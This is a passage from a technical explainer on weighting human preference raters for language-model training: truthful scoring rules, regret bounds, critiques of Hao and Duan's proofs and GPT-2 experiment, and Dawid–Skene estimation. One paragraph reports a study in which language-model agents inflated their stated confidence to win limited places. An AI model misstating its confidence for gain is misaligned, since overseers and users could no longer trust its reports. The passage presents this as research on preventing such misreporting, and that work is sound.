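- What happens when a rater skips work. Hao and Duan leave raters who can judge only some prompts to future research. The retail system leaves a person's weight unchanged when they abstain, but under Hao and Duan's rule this would reward absence, because everyone else's weight keeps falling. The company could instead reduce an absent rater's weight in proportion to the fall in the others' total, which keeps the absent rater's share the same.

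- How a label such as 0.57 enters training. DPO in its standard form, which is how Hao and Duan write it, takes a winner and a loser. The company could train on both orderings of the pair, counting one at 57% and the other at 43%. If it rounds the label to 1 instead, much of the reweighting has no effect: in the example above, the label rises from 0.57 to 0.84 over 100 rounds, and the first response is the winner throughout.

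## Checking whether honest reports earn the most weight

A rater reports before the reference answer is known, so an update rule rewards honesty only if the honest report gives the best average result under the rater's own beliefs. Hao and Duan's update meets this condition for raters who want raw weight, as a few lines of algebra prove. Raters who want a larger share of the total weight have a small incentive to misreport, and raters who want to change the model can have a large one.

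### The proof for raw weight

Suppose a rater believes with probability q that the reference answer will favor the first response, and reports r. The squared loss will be (1 − r)² if the answer is 1 and r² if it is 0, so the rater expects a loss of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. The second term comes from the rater's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected loss, and a report that is off by d adds d² to that loss. For a belief of 0.7, a report of 0.6 or 0.8 raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.22.

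Hao and Duan's update multiplies a rater's raw weight by one minus α times their average loss, so expected raw weight is highest when expected loss is lowest. This holds separately for each pair in a batch. Later updates multiply the remaining weight, so a rater who gives up expected weight now also carries less into later rounds.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved a more general result in 2017. When a rule multiplies a rater's weight by a factor that depends on the report and the answer, honesty gives the highest expected raw weight exactly when that factor is itself a proper scoring rule. A designer therefore has to check the factor as well as the loss. Bayes' rule, for example, multiplies a rater's weight by the probability the rater gave to the right answer. This corresponds to logarithmic loss, which is proper, but the expected factor for a rater with belief q and report r is qr + (1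 − q)(1 − r), and the rater maximizes that by reporting 0 or 1.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also showed that a group of colluding raters cannot raise its total expected weight by misreporting. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because each member's expected weight is calculated from that member's own belief. Suppose two raters with equal weights believe 0.6 and 0.8. If both report 0.7, their combined loss falls by 0.02 whichever answer is right, so raters who pool their weight are certain to gain. The average report is still 0.7, so the label stays the same, but the system can no longer learn which rater is more accurate.

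### Absolute loss, votes and rating scales

Under absolute loss, the plain distance between report and answer, the rater expects a loss of

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 if q is above one half and 0 if it is below. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one expert believes 0.49 and another is certain of 1. Their average belief is 0.745, but the first expert does best to report 0, which leaves the system with a tie. The problem also arises in practice, since FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error when the paper appeared.

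If raters can only vote, every report is 0 or 1, and squared and absolute loss are the same. Under squared loss, a rater does best with the permitted report closest to their belief, which here means voting for the response they think more likely to win. Votes don't record how confident raters are, and losing that information can reverse the label. Three raters with beliefs of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 have an average belief of 0.38, which favors the second response, but their votes average 0.67 and favor the first.

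A five-point scale scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 preserves much more of a rater's belief. A rater who believes 0.8 does best to choose 0.75, and nobody's best choice is more than 0.125 from their belief. This works only if the company tells raters which probability each point stands for, because "slightly better" could mean 0.6 to one person and 0.8 to another.

"Honest" also needs a definition when raters vote. In their analysis of voting, Hao and Duan call a vote truthful if the rater draws it at random from their belief, so a rater who thinks the first response has a 0.8 chance of being right votes for it 80% of the time. Their update would not reward truthful votes in this sense, because that rater expects a loss of 0.32, while a rater with the same belief who always votes for the first response expects 0.20. The update does reward raters for voting for the response they think is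 more likely to be right, which is a more natural definition of honesty.

### Weight share

The proof for raw weight leaves out the other raters, whose losses also affect a rater's share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues show that, under the same update, raters who want the largest expected share can gain by misreporting.

Their counterexample has one undecided rater among others who all report 0. Suppose Ines believes 0.5, Paul and Ruth report 0, all three have equal weights, and the step size is 0.5. The table shows what Ines can expect from three reports.

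| Ines's report | Share if the answer is 1 | Share if the answer is 0 | Expected share | Expected raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.551% | 0.87500 |
| 0.53 | 47.08% | 30.06% | 38.568% | 0.87455 |
| 0.60 | 47.92% | 29.08% | 38.497% | 0.87000 |

An honest report gives Ines the most raw weight, but a report of about 0.53 gives her the largest share of the total. If the answer is 1, Paul and Ruth each lose half their weight, so the total shrinks and each unit of Ines's raw weight gives her a larger share than it would if the answer were 0. She therefore gains by leaning toward 1. In general, raters gain by leaning toward the answer that would reduce the other raters' weight more.

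The gain is less than 0.0002 of the total weight, even with a step size of 0.5. With the recommended step size for three raters and 100 rounds, 0.099, the best report is about 0.508 and the gain is under two millionths. Ines also needs a good idea of what Paul and Ruth will report. Few raters would bother to misreport, but Freeman and colleagues point out that any rule that rewards misreporting, even slightly, gives raters a reason to study the rule and each other instead of the question.

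Their repair scores each rater relative to the group:

new share = old share × (1 − α × (rater's loss − weighted average loss))

Raters who do better than the weighted average gain share, and the others lose it. The gains and losses cancel, so the shares add up to one and the system never has to divide by a changing total. A rater's own loss also counts toward the average, but each unit of loss still reduces the rater's new share by a net α × (1 − old share) × old share. This amount is the same whichever answer is right, so the proof for squared loss applies again. In the example, Ines now expects a share of 36.11% from reporting 0.50 and 36.10% from reporting 0.53.

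Freeman and colleagues took the idea from wagering mechanisms, in which people stake money on their forecasts and the total paid out equals the total staked. Each rater in effect stakes a fraction α of their share every round. A company gives up very little by adopting the repair. In the first round of the earlier example, where Ines reported 0.9, Paul 0.6 and Ruth 0.2, it gives the same new shares, to a tenth of a percentage point, as Hao and Duan's update.

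### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge's factor, e^(−α × loss), is a curve, and the curve changes a rater's incentives. Cutting the loss by a small amount raises the factor more when the loss is already low, and a confident rater's loss is low when the likelier answer turns out to be right. The rater therefore gains by shaving a little off the loss in the likely case and accepting a larger one in the unlikely case, which means exaggerating. Setting the derivative of expected weight to zero gives the best report:

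r / (1 − r) = q / (1 − q) × e^(α(2r − 1))

At a step size of 0.1, a rater who believes 0.8 maximizes expected weight by reporting about 0.81, which earns roughly a thousandth of one percent more than reporting 0.8. The best report rises to 0.85 at a step size of 0.5 and to 0.90 at a step size of 1. A rater who believes exactly 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate.

Hao and Duan blame misreporting for the result of their GPT-2 experiment, where training on labels from Hedge made the model worse. The incentive to misreport seems too weak to explain this. At the step sizes they recommend for 20 rounds and 5 to 25 raters, a rater whose belief is 0.8 would report only 0.83 or 0.84.

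EXP3, a version of Hedge that consults one rater per round, strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. It divides a rater's loss by that rater's chance of selection, which acts like a larger step size. In the first round, when all N raters have the same chance, the effective step size is N times the stated one. With 50 raters, 2,500 rounds and the settings Hao and Duan use for comparison, it is about 0.11, and the best report for a rater whose belief is 0.8 is again 0.81. For a rater with the same belief but the lowest possible chance of selection, the effective step size is 0.5 and the best report is 0.85. The raters whom the system consults least, usually because of poor records, have the most reason to exaggerate.

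### Raters who plan ahead

So far the raters have considered only their weight in the next round. Hao and Duan extend their proof to a whole project by arguing that a misreport lowers expected weight in the next round and every later round. The argument holds if the rater thinks that the answer in one round reveals nothing about how well they will do later. Otherwise, weight can be worth more to them after one answer than after the other. Suppose Ines thinks the probability of a 1 is 0.5, and that a 1 would confirm that she understands customers' tastes and will do well from then on. If each unit of weight would earn her 10% more in later rounds after a 1 than after a 0, her best report is 0.524.

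Raters who care about their share of the total weight have another reason to plan ahead. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two raters and two rounds in which honest reports don't earn the most weight, even under their repaired update. In the first round, one rater believes 0.7 and the other reports 0.4. In the second, the first rater believes 0.6, the other reports 0, and the first expects to come out well ahead. A rater gains most from a better report when the shares are about equal, so the first rater wants to avoid a large swing in either direction before the second round. With a step size of 0.5, their best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7, which gains them four millionths of the total weight. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether larger gains are possible in other cases.

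Planning matters more when the reward comes at the end. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting contest, scored its own forecasters and gave the top 2% perks such as paid conference travel. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, designed the first rules that are exactly truthful for raters who care about any future round and whose average regret still shrinks toward zero. Their rule for choosing a rater replaces the weights with a lottery:

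1. For each past round, the system draws one rater at random, with equal chances.
2. It gives that rater a bad mark with probability 1/2 + loss/4, using the rater's loss from that round.
3. It selects the rater with the fewest bad marks and breaks ties at random.

Before the next selection, the system discards all the marks and draws them again. A report can affect only the rater's own chance of a mark for that round, and an extra mark never helps the rater. That chance rises linearly with squared loss, so an honest report minimizes it, whichever future selection the rater cares about. Because the marks are redrawn, even a rater with a terrible record might be selected, so every report has some chance of mattering.

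The drawback is slow learning, because each past round marks at most one rater. With three raters, a loss of 0.01 gives Ines a 16.8% chance of a mark per round, and a loss of 0.64 gives Ruth a 22% chance. After 100 rounds, Ruth would still have roughly an 11% chance of selection, whereas Hao and Duan's update would have cut her share to 0.1%.

Komiyama and colleagues also assume that each rater believes the reference answers and the other raters' reports are independent across rounds. This assumption is less plausible in preference rating. If customers favor the long response this week, a rater will reasonably expect them to favor long responses next week.

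### Planning when the system consults one rater

In Hao and Duan's variant with one rater per round, a report affects both the rater's next weight and how often the system will consult that rater. Only raters whom the system consults can lose weight. The formal proof covers the next round. For later rounds, they repeat the argument that a misreport lowers all later weights, although they acknowledge in a footnote that reports change later chances of selection.

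Working through three rounds shows a small gap in the proof, so the claim of exact truthfulness fails. A rater with more weight is more likely to be chosen and penalized in the second round, but the rule divides the penalty by the chance of selection, and the two effects cancel. However, the floor on raw weights and the correction factor (1 − α/s), where s is the chance of selection, make expected weight in the third round a slightly curved function of weight in the second. Because of this curve, avoiding a bad outcome is worth a little more than achieving a good one, which favors reports closer to 0.5. With five raters, the largest floor that the regret proof allows, and an expected second-round loss of 0.2, a rater who believes 0.8 would shift their first report by about 0.00001, which is too little for a real rater to notice.

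A rater has a larger incentive to misreport when they want a better chance of selection than when they want more raw weight. With five raters and 2,500 rounds, a rater who wants to be selected and whose belief is 0.8 does best with a first report of about 0.799.

Komiyama and colleagues offer an exactly truthful alternative for this setting too. In a randomly chosen fraction of rounds, their system picks a rater uniformly at random and counts the result towards the raters' scores. In the other rounds, it consults the rater with the fewest bad marks and leaves the scores unchanged. Raters must not be able to tell which rounds count, since reports in the other rounds have no consequences for them. With 50 raters and 2,500 rounds, the recommended fraction is 27%, and in those rounds the system would choose raters without regard to accuracy.

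### When a report buys something besides weight

All these rules deter a small misreport only weakly, because being off by d adds d² to the expected loss. This is enough when the rater has no incentive to misreport. But if misreporting brings some benefit, the rater can usually choose the size of the misreport so that the benefit exceeds the added loss.

Pay tiers are a common reason that raters benefit from misreporting. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that sets a rater's weight to 1 for a report within 0.2 of the answer, to 0.5 for one within 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the answer is 1 with probability 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. A company that used squared loss but paid a bonus only to raters above some cutoff would create a similar problem, because Hao and Duan's proof covers raters who care about their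 expected weight, not those who care about reaching a cutoff.

Raters can also benefit from exaggerating if reports decide who gets influence in the same round, for example if a company sends difficult pairs to whoever reports the most confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that compete for a limited number of places. They prove that an agent gains from inflating its report by d to win a place whenever the place is worth more than ηd², where η is the importance of the accuracy score in the agent's payoff. If a place is worth 0.01 and η is 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration smaller than 0.1 that wins it the place.

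In their experiment, language models that would benefit from selection raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on average, and 96% of those that could cross the cutoff this way did. Adding a squared-loss score reduced the increase to 0.07, but 52% still crossed. The percentages may not carry over to people, since these were AI agents with explicit payoffs, but the result agrees with the algebra.

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues subtract the value of selection from each agent's payoff, charge agents for displacing others, and keep the accuracy score. When the agents could see the expected payoff of each possible report, this reduced the average gap between report and belief from 0.33 to 0.01. The remedy works only for benefits that the platform controls and can price, so it cannot offset a rater's private wish for the model to favor one side of a political dispute.

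### Raters who want to change the model

A rater who cares about the label benefits immediately from misreporting. If Ines has a third of the weight, moving her report by 0.1 moves the label by 0.033. At a step size of 0.099, this misreport reduces her raw weight by about 0.1% in expectation. Halving the misreport halves its effect on the label but quarters the expected loss of weight, so some misreporting is worthwhile for any rater who cares about the label at all.

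Using the median report as the label removes this incentive when each rater wants the label to be close to their own belief. Suppose Ines, Paul and Ruth report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With a plain average, Ines can raise the label from 0.57 to 0.60 by exaggerating to 1. With the median, the label stays at 0.6 for any report she makes above 0.6. But a median also ignores track records, and Hao and Duan show that it can keep following inaccurate raters forever, even when one rater is always right. It also doesn't make reports accurate if what a rater wants differs from what they believe. Someone who thinks customers will probably prefer the second response, but wants the model to learn the first, will report a high number for the first.

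Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any training method that gives raters no reason to misreport must, in the worst case, produce a model that performs k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. Their own method only approximately removes the incentive to misreport. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines the estimates by a median. If the data cover the relevant behavior well enough, the result approaches the best possible model as the number of raters and comparisons increases.

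Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe two kinds of rule that are fully protected against misreporting when each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. One holds a separate vote on every question the model will face. Only the direction of a vote counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. The other, random dictatorship, picks one person by lottery and gives the model that person's preferences. Misreporting can only hurt the person picked, and nobody else's report affects the result.

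Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is protected against strategic misreporting exactly when other people's reports fix a menu of possible models for each person, and each person gets their favorite from that menu. Dynamic weighting works differently over several rounds. Hao and Duan's one-rater variant resembles random dictatorship within a round, but raters can raise their chances of being chosen later by building a good record, which gives them more influence over what the model learns.

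### Earning weight honestly and spending it later

A patient rater can exploit this. Suppose Ines reports honestly for 50 rounds and reaches a 66% share, as in the earlier example with a step size of 0.099. Then, on a pair she cares about, she believes 0.9 but reports 0, while Paul and Ruth report 0.6 and 0.2 as usual. The label falls from 0.79 to 0.19. If the reference answer turns out to be 1, her share drops to 64%, whereas an honest report would have raised it to 67%. If that pair is one of 20 in the round and she is honest about the rest, the lie lowers her raw weight by only about half a percent.

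If Ines keeps reporting 0 in every round from then on, and the answer is always 1, the labels stay on the wrong side of 0.5 for 28 rounds. The regret guarantee does not rule this out, because regret adds up losses over the whole project and counts every pair equally. Ines can therefore be accurate on thousands of pairs she does not care about and dishonest on the few she does.

A company could limit the damage by keeping a reputation score for each rater. The system would compare each label with the one it would have produced without the rater, then raise the rater's score by any reduction in loss from their report and lower it by any increase. It would also limit each rater's influence so that no single report could push their score below zero. The total harm a rater did could then never exceed the total good by more than their starting score. That starting score would have to be close to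 zero, because otherwise a rater could open many accounts and use each one to do a little harm.

Even this guarantee leaves Ines considerable freedom to lie. In round 51, an honest report from her would reduce the label's squared loss by 0.14 compared with leaving her out, and her lie would increase it by 0.47. Three or four honest rounds would therefore offset each lie. Penalizing errors on important pairs more heavily would help, but only if the company knew which pairs were important before it collected the reports. A fixed cap on weight share does not require that knowledge. With a cap of 40%, and Paul and Ruth dividing the rest in proportion to their weights, Ines's lie would move the label by 0.36 instead of 0.59. But the cap would also apply when she was honest, lowering the label on an ordinary pair from 0.79 to 0.70.

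## Measuring what weighting gains over simple averaging

The main argument for dynamic weighting is a regret bound, which limits how much less accurate the system's labels can be than the best rater's reports. For N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan prove that total regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). Average regret per round shrinks toward zero as a project goes on, whereas a plain average can remain much less accurate than the best rater however long the project runs. The gain in a real project could be small, because the bound is very loose for short projects and the best rater is sometimes less accurate than the whole group combined.

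### Where the regret bound comes from

The proof tracks the total weight, which is the sum of all the raw weights. It starts at N because each of the N raters starts with a weight of 1.

The final total cannot be smaller than the best rater's raw weight alone. That weight is the product of the factors (1 − α × loss) from every round, where α is the step size. Since ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² when x is at most 1/2, and no loss exceeds 1,

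ln(final total / N) ≥ −αL − α²T − ln N

where L is the best rater's total loss.

The total also has to shrink when raters make errors. Each round, the update multiplies it by one minus α times the weighted average of the raters' losses. If these averages add up to A over the project, then

ln(final total / N) ≤ −αA + α²T/8

Putting the two limits together and dividing by α gives

A − L ≤ (ln N)/α + 9αT/8

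A is the expected loss if the system used one rater's report each round, chosen with probability equal to that rater's share of the total weight. The system instead uses the weighted average of the reports, and the squared loss of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the squared losses. The regret is therefore at most A − L, and the recommended step size makes the right-hand side equal to 3√(T ln N / 2).

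The α²T/8 term in the proof is unnecessary, because ln(1 − x) is never greater than −x. Without that term, the best step size gives a bound of 2√(T ln N), which is 6% lower and matches the bound that Freeman and colleagues prove for their repaired update.

### The bound in numbers

The table shows the bound on average regret per round.

| Rounds | 5 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
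| 100 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A system that ignored its raters and labeled every pair 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 per pair. With five raters, the bound stays above 0.25 until round 116 even if one rater is perfect, so before then it does not guarantee that weighting beats labeling every pair 0.5. If the best rater's average loss is 0.16, the bound takes about 900 rounds to fall below 0.25. Both of Hao and Duan's papers give weekly updates as an example, and 116 weekly rounds take more than two years.

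Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. In the earlier 100-round example with Ines, Paul and Ruth, the total loss is 1 for Ines's reports, 18.8 for the plain average, and about 6.3 for Hao and Duan's update. The update's regret is therefore about 5.3, while the bound is 22.2. Weighting helps a great deal here because Ines is much better than the others and all three err in the same direction.

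### Cases where simpler methods never catch up

Hao and Duan prove that three simpler methods can have linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average per round never shrinks. Their proofs use examples in which one rater is always right and most of the others are badly wrong.

Suppose one of five raters is always right and the other four always report the opposite. The plain average of their reports is then off by 0.8 on every pair, a squared loss of 0.64, while the best rater's loss is zero. The median of the same reports does worse, with a loss of 1 on every pair.

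The third method, Dawid–Skene-type estimation, has no access to the reference answers. It first assumes that each rater is right more often than not, so its initial estimate of the truth follows the majority. It then raises its estimate of the majority's reliability, which increases the probability it assigns to the same wrong answers. Hao and Duan show that it can settle on these answers permanently, again with a loss of 1 per pair.

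These are worst cases. A company that checked a few answers would soon notice that four raters were always wrong, and could reverse their votes. Regret can also be linear when the loss per round is tiny, as with a method that trails the best rater by 0.001 every round. The comparison is uneven because, of the four methods, only Hao and Duan's update uses the reference answers. Part of its advantage comes from those answers, and a different formula that used them might do as well.

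The two papers disagree about whether the median is truthful. In 2024, Hao and Duan assumed that raters want their own report to be the median. If everyone else reports the same number, such as 0.3, a rater who reports anything else has no chance of being chosen, so all the raters may settle on that number whatever they believe. In 2026, Hao and Duan instead cited the classic result that a median is truthful when people want the outcome to be close to their own preference. They then proved that the median's regret can be linear even if everyone is honest, which is more damaging because it doesn't depend on what raters want.

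### When the group beats its best member

Regret compares the system with the best single rater, which can be a low standard. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right (probability 0.343) or exactly two are (probability 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. A system that matched the best rater would have no regret but would be wrong more often than a simple majority vote.

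The same pattern holds for squared loss. If the raters vote 0 or 1, each has an expected loss of 0.30, but the average of their votes has an expected loss of 0.16. In general, the label's loss equals the weighted average of the raters' losses minus the weighted variance of their reports. The last step of the regret proof drops that variance, so the regret bound leaves out the benefit of combining raters who make different mistakes.

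Hao and Duan's update can lose this benefit in practice too. Suppose one rater is right 75% of the time, the other two are right 70% of the time, and batches are large enough for chance variation to average out. The table gives the expected loss of the label.

| Method | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.148 |
| Hao and Duan's update, at the end of a 500-round project | 0.158 |
| Hao and Duan's update, at the end of a 10,000-round project | 0.245 |
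| Best rater alone | 0.250 |

After 10,000 rounds, a five-point lead in accuracy has given the best rater almost 99% of the weight, and the labels are much worse than if the company had never adjusted the weights. The regret bound still holds, since 0.245 is below 0.250. Capping each rater's share of the weight at 40% would keep the loss at about 0.146, slightly better than the plain average. The cap also limits manipulation.

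The benefit of averaging depends on raters making independent errors. If three raters all made the same mistakes, their majority vote would be right only as often as a single rater. Real raters share some mistakes but not all. A company with reference answers can measure the gain from weighting directly by comparing the loss of its weighted labels with the loss of a plain average on the same pairs.

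A better standard would be the best fixed mix of raters, chosen afterwards. Freeman and colleagues suggest this because their update did much better than its bound when it averaged reports instead of picking one. They leave open whether anyone can prove a better guarantee against such a mix.

### What honest reporting costs

The next table compares how fast regret can grow, ignoring constant factors, under rules designed to make honest reporting in raters' interest. The rows vary what raters want, and the columns vary how many reports the system receives each round.

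| What raters care about | All raters report | One rater reports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | √(T ln N), Hao and Duan | √(NT ln N), stated by Hao and Duan, but the proof fails |
| Weight share in the next round | √(T ln N), Freeman and colleagues | T^(2/3) × (N ln N)^(1/3), Freeman and colleagues; √(NT), Zimmert and Marinov |
| Chance of selection in any future round | √(NT) × log T, Komiyama and colleagues | T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T, Komiyama and colleagues |

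Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds if total regret grows with √T, and eight times as many if it grows with T^(2/3).

It was initially unclear whether Freeman and colleagues' one-rater rule learned that slowly or their regret bound was too loose. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* settled this by constructing, for any settings of the rule, a sequence of losses that makes regret grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). In this sequence, the system's estimates of the best rater's loss are very noisy for much of the project, although that rater still finishes ahead. Zimmert and Marinov then showed that this limit does not apply to all truthful rules. Their small correction to the rule reduces regret to √(NT ln N), and another of their designs reaches √(NT), the best possible rate even when raters are always honest. If each rater's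 accuracy stays constant and one rater is clearly the best, regret under the second design grows only with the logarithm of T.

Rules for raters who plan ahead may have to learn more slowly. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful rule can improve on the dependence on T and N they obtain when all raters report, or on T^(2/3) when only one does, but they have not proved either limit. They say that one extra report per round would reduce the T^(2/3) rate.

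Hao and Duan's bound for consulting one rater per round is wrong. One step in the proof replaces 1/N with 2β/N on the grounds that β, the floor on raw weights, is at most 1/2. That makes the term smaller, but the step is valid only if the replacement is at least as large as 1/N.

The rule itself is also flawed because every rater's score, including the best rater's, shrinks over time while the floor stays fixed. Suppose the best of five raters has a loss of 0.2 per round and the others 0.4, in a project of 100,000 rounds. By the end, the best rater's score is about one millionth and the floor is 0.007, so all five raw weights are nearly equal and the system picks raters almost at random. It then loses about 0.16 more per round than the best rater, and a longer project does not reduce this gap. Hao and Duan's simulation would not have revealed this problem because its best rater was nearly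 perfect and lost almost no weight. Setting the floor as a share of the total weight, as Freeman and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

Requiring exact truthfulness also weakens the regret guarantee when all raters report. Freeman and colleagues point out that raters benefit from exaggerating slightly under Hedge, but that it can keep total regret on squared loss proportional to ln N regardless of the number of rounds. With a step size of 1/2, the limit is 2 ln N, or about 3.2 for five raters, compared with 60 for Hao and Duan's update over 500 rounds. At that step size, a rater whose true belief is 0.8 would report 0.85. By the rater's own estimate, this exaggeration adds about 0.0025 to the loss on each pair, or a little over 1 over 500 rounds with one pair each. A company that cares mainly about accurate labels might reasonably accept that much exaggeration.

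### Tests on simulated raters and football forecasts

In 2024, Hao and Duan tested their update on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, but generated the raters' preferences and the reference answers at random. With 100 raters and 50 prompts per round, they reported that average regret fell toward zero under their update but not under the plain average or the median.

The paper's description of the data does not fit this result. If 100 raters independently report random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answers are random too, each rater has an expected loss of about 0.33. The average of their reports is close to 0.5, so its loss is about 0.25, lower than every individual rater's. The simulated raters must therefore have differed in some way that the paper leaves out.

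The 2026 simulation has five raters and runs for 500 rounds. One rater is nearly perfect, and another does no better than always answering 0.5. The other three give reports that are off by about 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and they lean toward the wrong response on every pair. A plain average of all five has a loss of about 0.28, which is worse than labeling everything 0.5.

Weighting looks very good under these conditions. Applying the update to these errors gives an average regret of about 0.03 per round, compared with 0.28 for the plain average and a bound of 0.12. But three of the five raters would be more useful if the company reversed their answers, and only one is worth finding. The simulation doesn't include a group of competent raters with different strengths, the case where averaging would be hardest to beat.

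Freeman and colleagues used real people's forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which the public predicted the winners of American football games, 267 per season. More than 15,000 people took part in the 2018–19 season, but only 302 forecast every game. The researchers drew groups of different sizes from those 302, ran each rule 50 times per group, and repeated the test with the following season's data.

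Their repaired update, which removes the incentive to seek weight share, performed almost exactly like the ordinary update that Hao and Duan use. Hedge had lower regret than both. Their rule for raters who plan ahead did worse, especially in large groups. All the rules received the same forecasts, so the test measured how well each rule learned, not whether it made people more honest. The test used real forecasts but didn't include a plain average, so it doesn't show how much weighting gains over simple averaging.

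### Training GPT-2 on radio data

Hao and Duan's 2026 paper also contains their only experiment that measures a trained model. They used a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions over four channels, recorded with five software-controlled radios. The raters estimated whether a channel was busy, with different amounts of noise and bias. In each of 20 rounds, Hao and Duan merged these estimates into labels for 20,000 training examples, trained GPT-2 on them by DPO, and tested it on 5,000 later examples. The model's answer was whichever word it gave the higher probability, "BUSY" or "IDLE".

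They measured success by a "win rate", the share of test prompts that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. The term usually means how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Their measure leaves out prompts that the original model got right and the trained model got wrong. Suppose the original model is right 60% of the time. A model that always gave the opposite answer would be right only 40% of the time, yet its win rate would be 40%, the highest possible.

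Hao and Duan report that their update had the highest win rate in every comparison, for several sizes of GPT-2 and for groups of 5, 15 and 25 raters. The median came second. They show these results in charts and give no numbers in the text. They also claim that labels from Hedge or Dawid–Skene-type estimation left the model worse than the original, but a win rate can't support this because it never falls below zero.

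One competing method, Liu and Etesami's 2025 online mixture of experts, combines the experts' answers by a weighted majority vote and updates the weights over time. In Hao and Duan's test, this method and a Bayesian method that estimates each rater's accuracy had win rates close to those of Hedge and Dawid–Skene-type estimation. Hao and Duan explain that neither the mixture of experts nor the Bayesian method filters out strategic misreports.

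This explanation is hard to assess because the paper doesn't say which raters misreported, by how much, or whether the misreporting differed between methods. The dataset contains radio measurements, and radios don't misreport to gain influence, so the researchers must have added any misreporting. The missing details matter most for Hedge, which is so similar to Hao and Duan's update that a large gap between the two probably comes from the undisclosed misreports or some other feature of the setup.

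The regret bound does not explain the result either. For five raters and 20 rounds it is 0.60, too high to guarantee anything useful. With the recommended step size of 0.27, a rater whose mean loss is 0.1 lower than another's ends the project with less than twice the other's weight. Unless the raters differed greatly in accuracy, the final labels would have been fairly close to a plain average. The experiment did not include a model trained on plain averages, so it cannot show whether the weights improved the model.

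The GPT-2 experiment also provides little evidence about chat models, since the model only had to choose between two words. A relevant test would use people's judgments of chatbot responses to train one model on weighted labels and another on simple averages, then have different people compare the two models' responses.

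## Estimating reliability when there is no answer key

The update rules above need a reference answer for every pair. A company without reference answers can still estimate its raters' reliability from how often they agree with each other. The usual tool is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply it, or a closely related model, to preference data. The estimates can be good when raters make mistakes independently, but they can be badly wrong when many raters share a mistake or a taste. Sometimes the votes show no sign of the error.

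### What agreement reveals

Suppose Ines picks the better response 90% of the time, and Paul and Ruth each pick it 60% of the time. Each rater errs independently of the others, with the same accuracy whichever response is better. Ines and Paul agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs. Ines and Ruth also agree on 58%, and Paul and Ruth agree on 52%.

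The company sees only the votes, but it can work backward from these agreement rates. Call a rater's edge twice their accuracy minus one, so a coin flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. For any two independent raters, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. The product is 0.16 for Ines and Paul, 0.16 for Ines and Ruth, and 0.04 for Paul and Ruth, so

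(Ines's edge)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

Ines's edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The company has found this without knowing a single right answer.

The calculation needs at least three raters. With only two, an agreement rate of 58% could mean accuracies of 90% and 60%, or 70% for both. It also needs many votes, because even with 600 pairs, chance commonly moves an agreement rate by two percentage points. If Paul and Ruth happened to agree on 54% of pairs instead of 52%, Ines's estimated accuracy would drop to 78%.

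### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to any number of raters and possible answers. It assumes that each pair has a hidden true label and that each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The following table describes a rater who leans toward whichever response comes first.

| True label | Rater picks the first | Rater picks the second |
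|---|---|---|
| First is better | 95% | 5% |
| Second is better | 45% | 55% |

This rater's vote for the second response is strong evidence, because it is 11 times as likely if the second response is better than if the first is. A vote for the first response is only about twice as likely if the first is better than if the second is. A single accuracy figure of 75% would hide this difference.

The company could fill in the tables by counting errors if it knew the true labels, and it could work out the probable labels if it knew the tables. Since it knows neither, it alternates between estimating each from the other, a procedure called expectation–maximization (EM).

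1. It estimates the labels from the current tables. For each pair, the probability of true label t is

   P(t) = π(t) × C₁(t, vote₁) × C₂(t, vote₂) × … / (the same product summed over all possible labels)

Here π(t) is the estimated share of all pairs with label t, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the entry in rater j's table for answering k when the true label is t.

2. It re-estimates the tables from those probabilities:

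   Cⱼ(t, k) = (sum of P(t) over pairs where rater j answered k) / (sum of P(t) over all pairs rater j judged)

   The new π(t) is the average of P(t) over all pairs.

Estimation usually starts from the majority vote. In the example, Ines agrees with the majority on 82% of pairs, and Paul and Ruth on 76%. Paul and Ruth's figures are too high because the two of them often form the majority together. One pass through both steps changes the estimates to 78% for Ines and 70% for the other two. With enough votes, further passes bring them toward the true values of 90% and 60%. Each pass requires only counting and multiplication, but this takes well over a hundred passes because Paul and Ruth's votes contain so little information.

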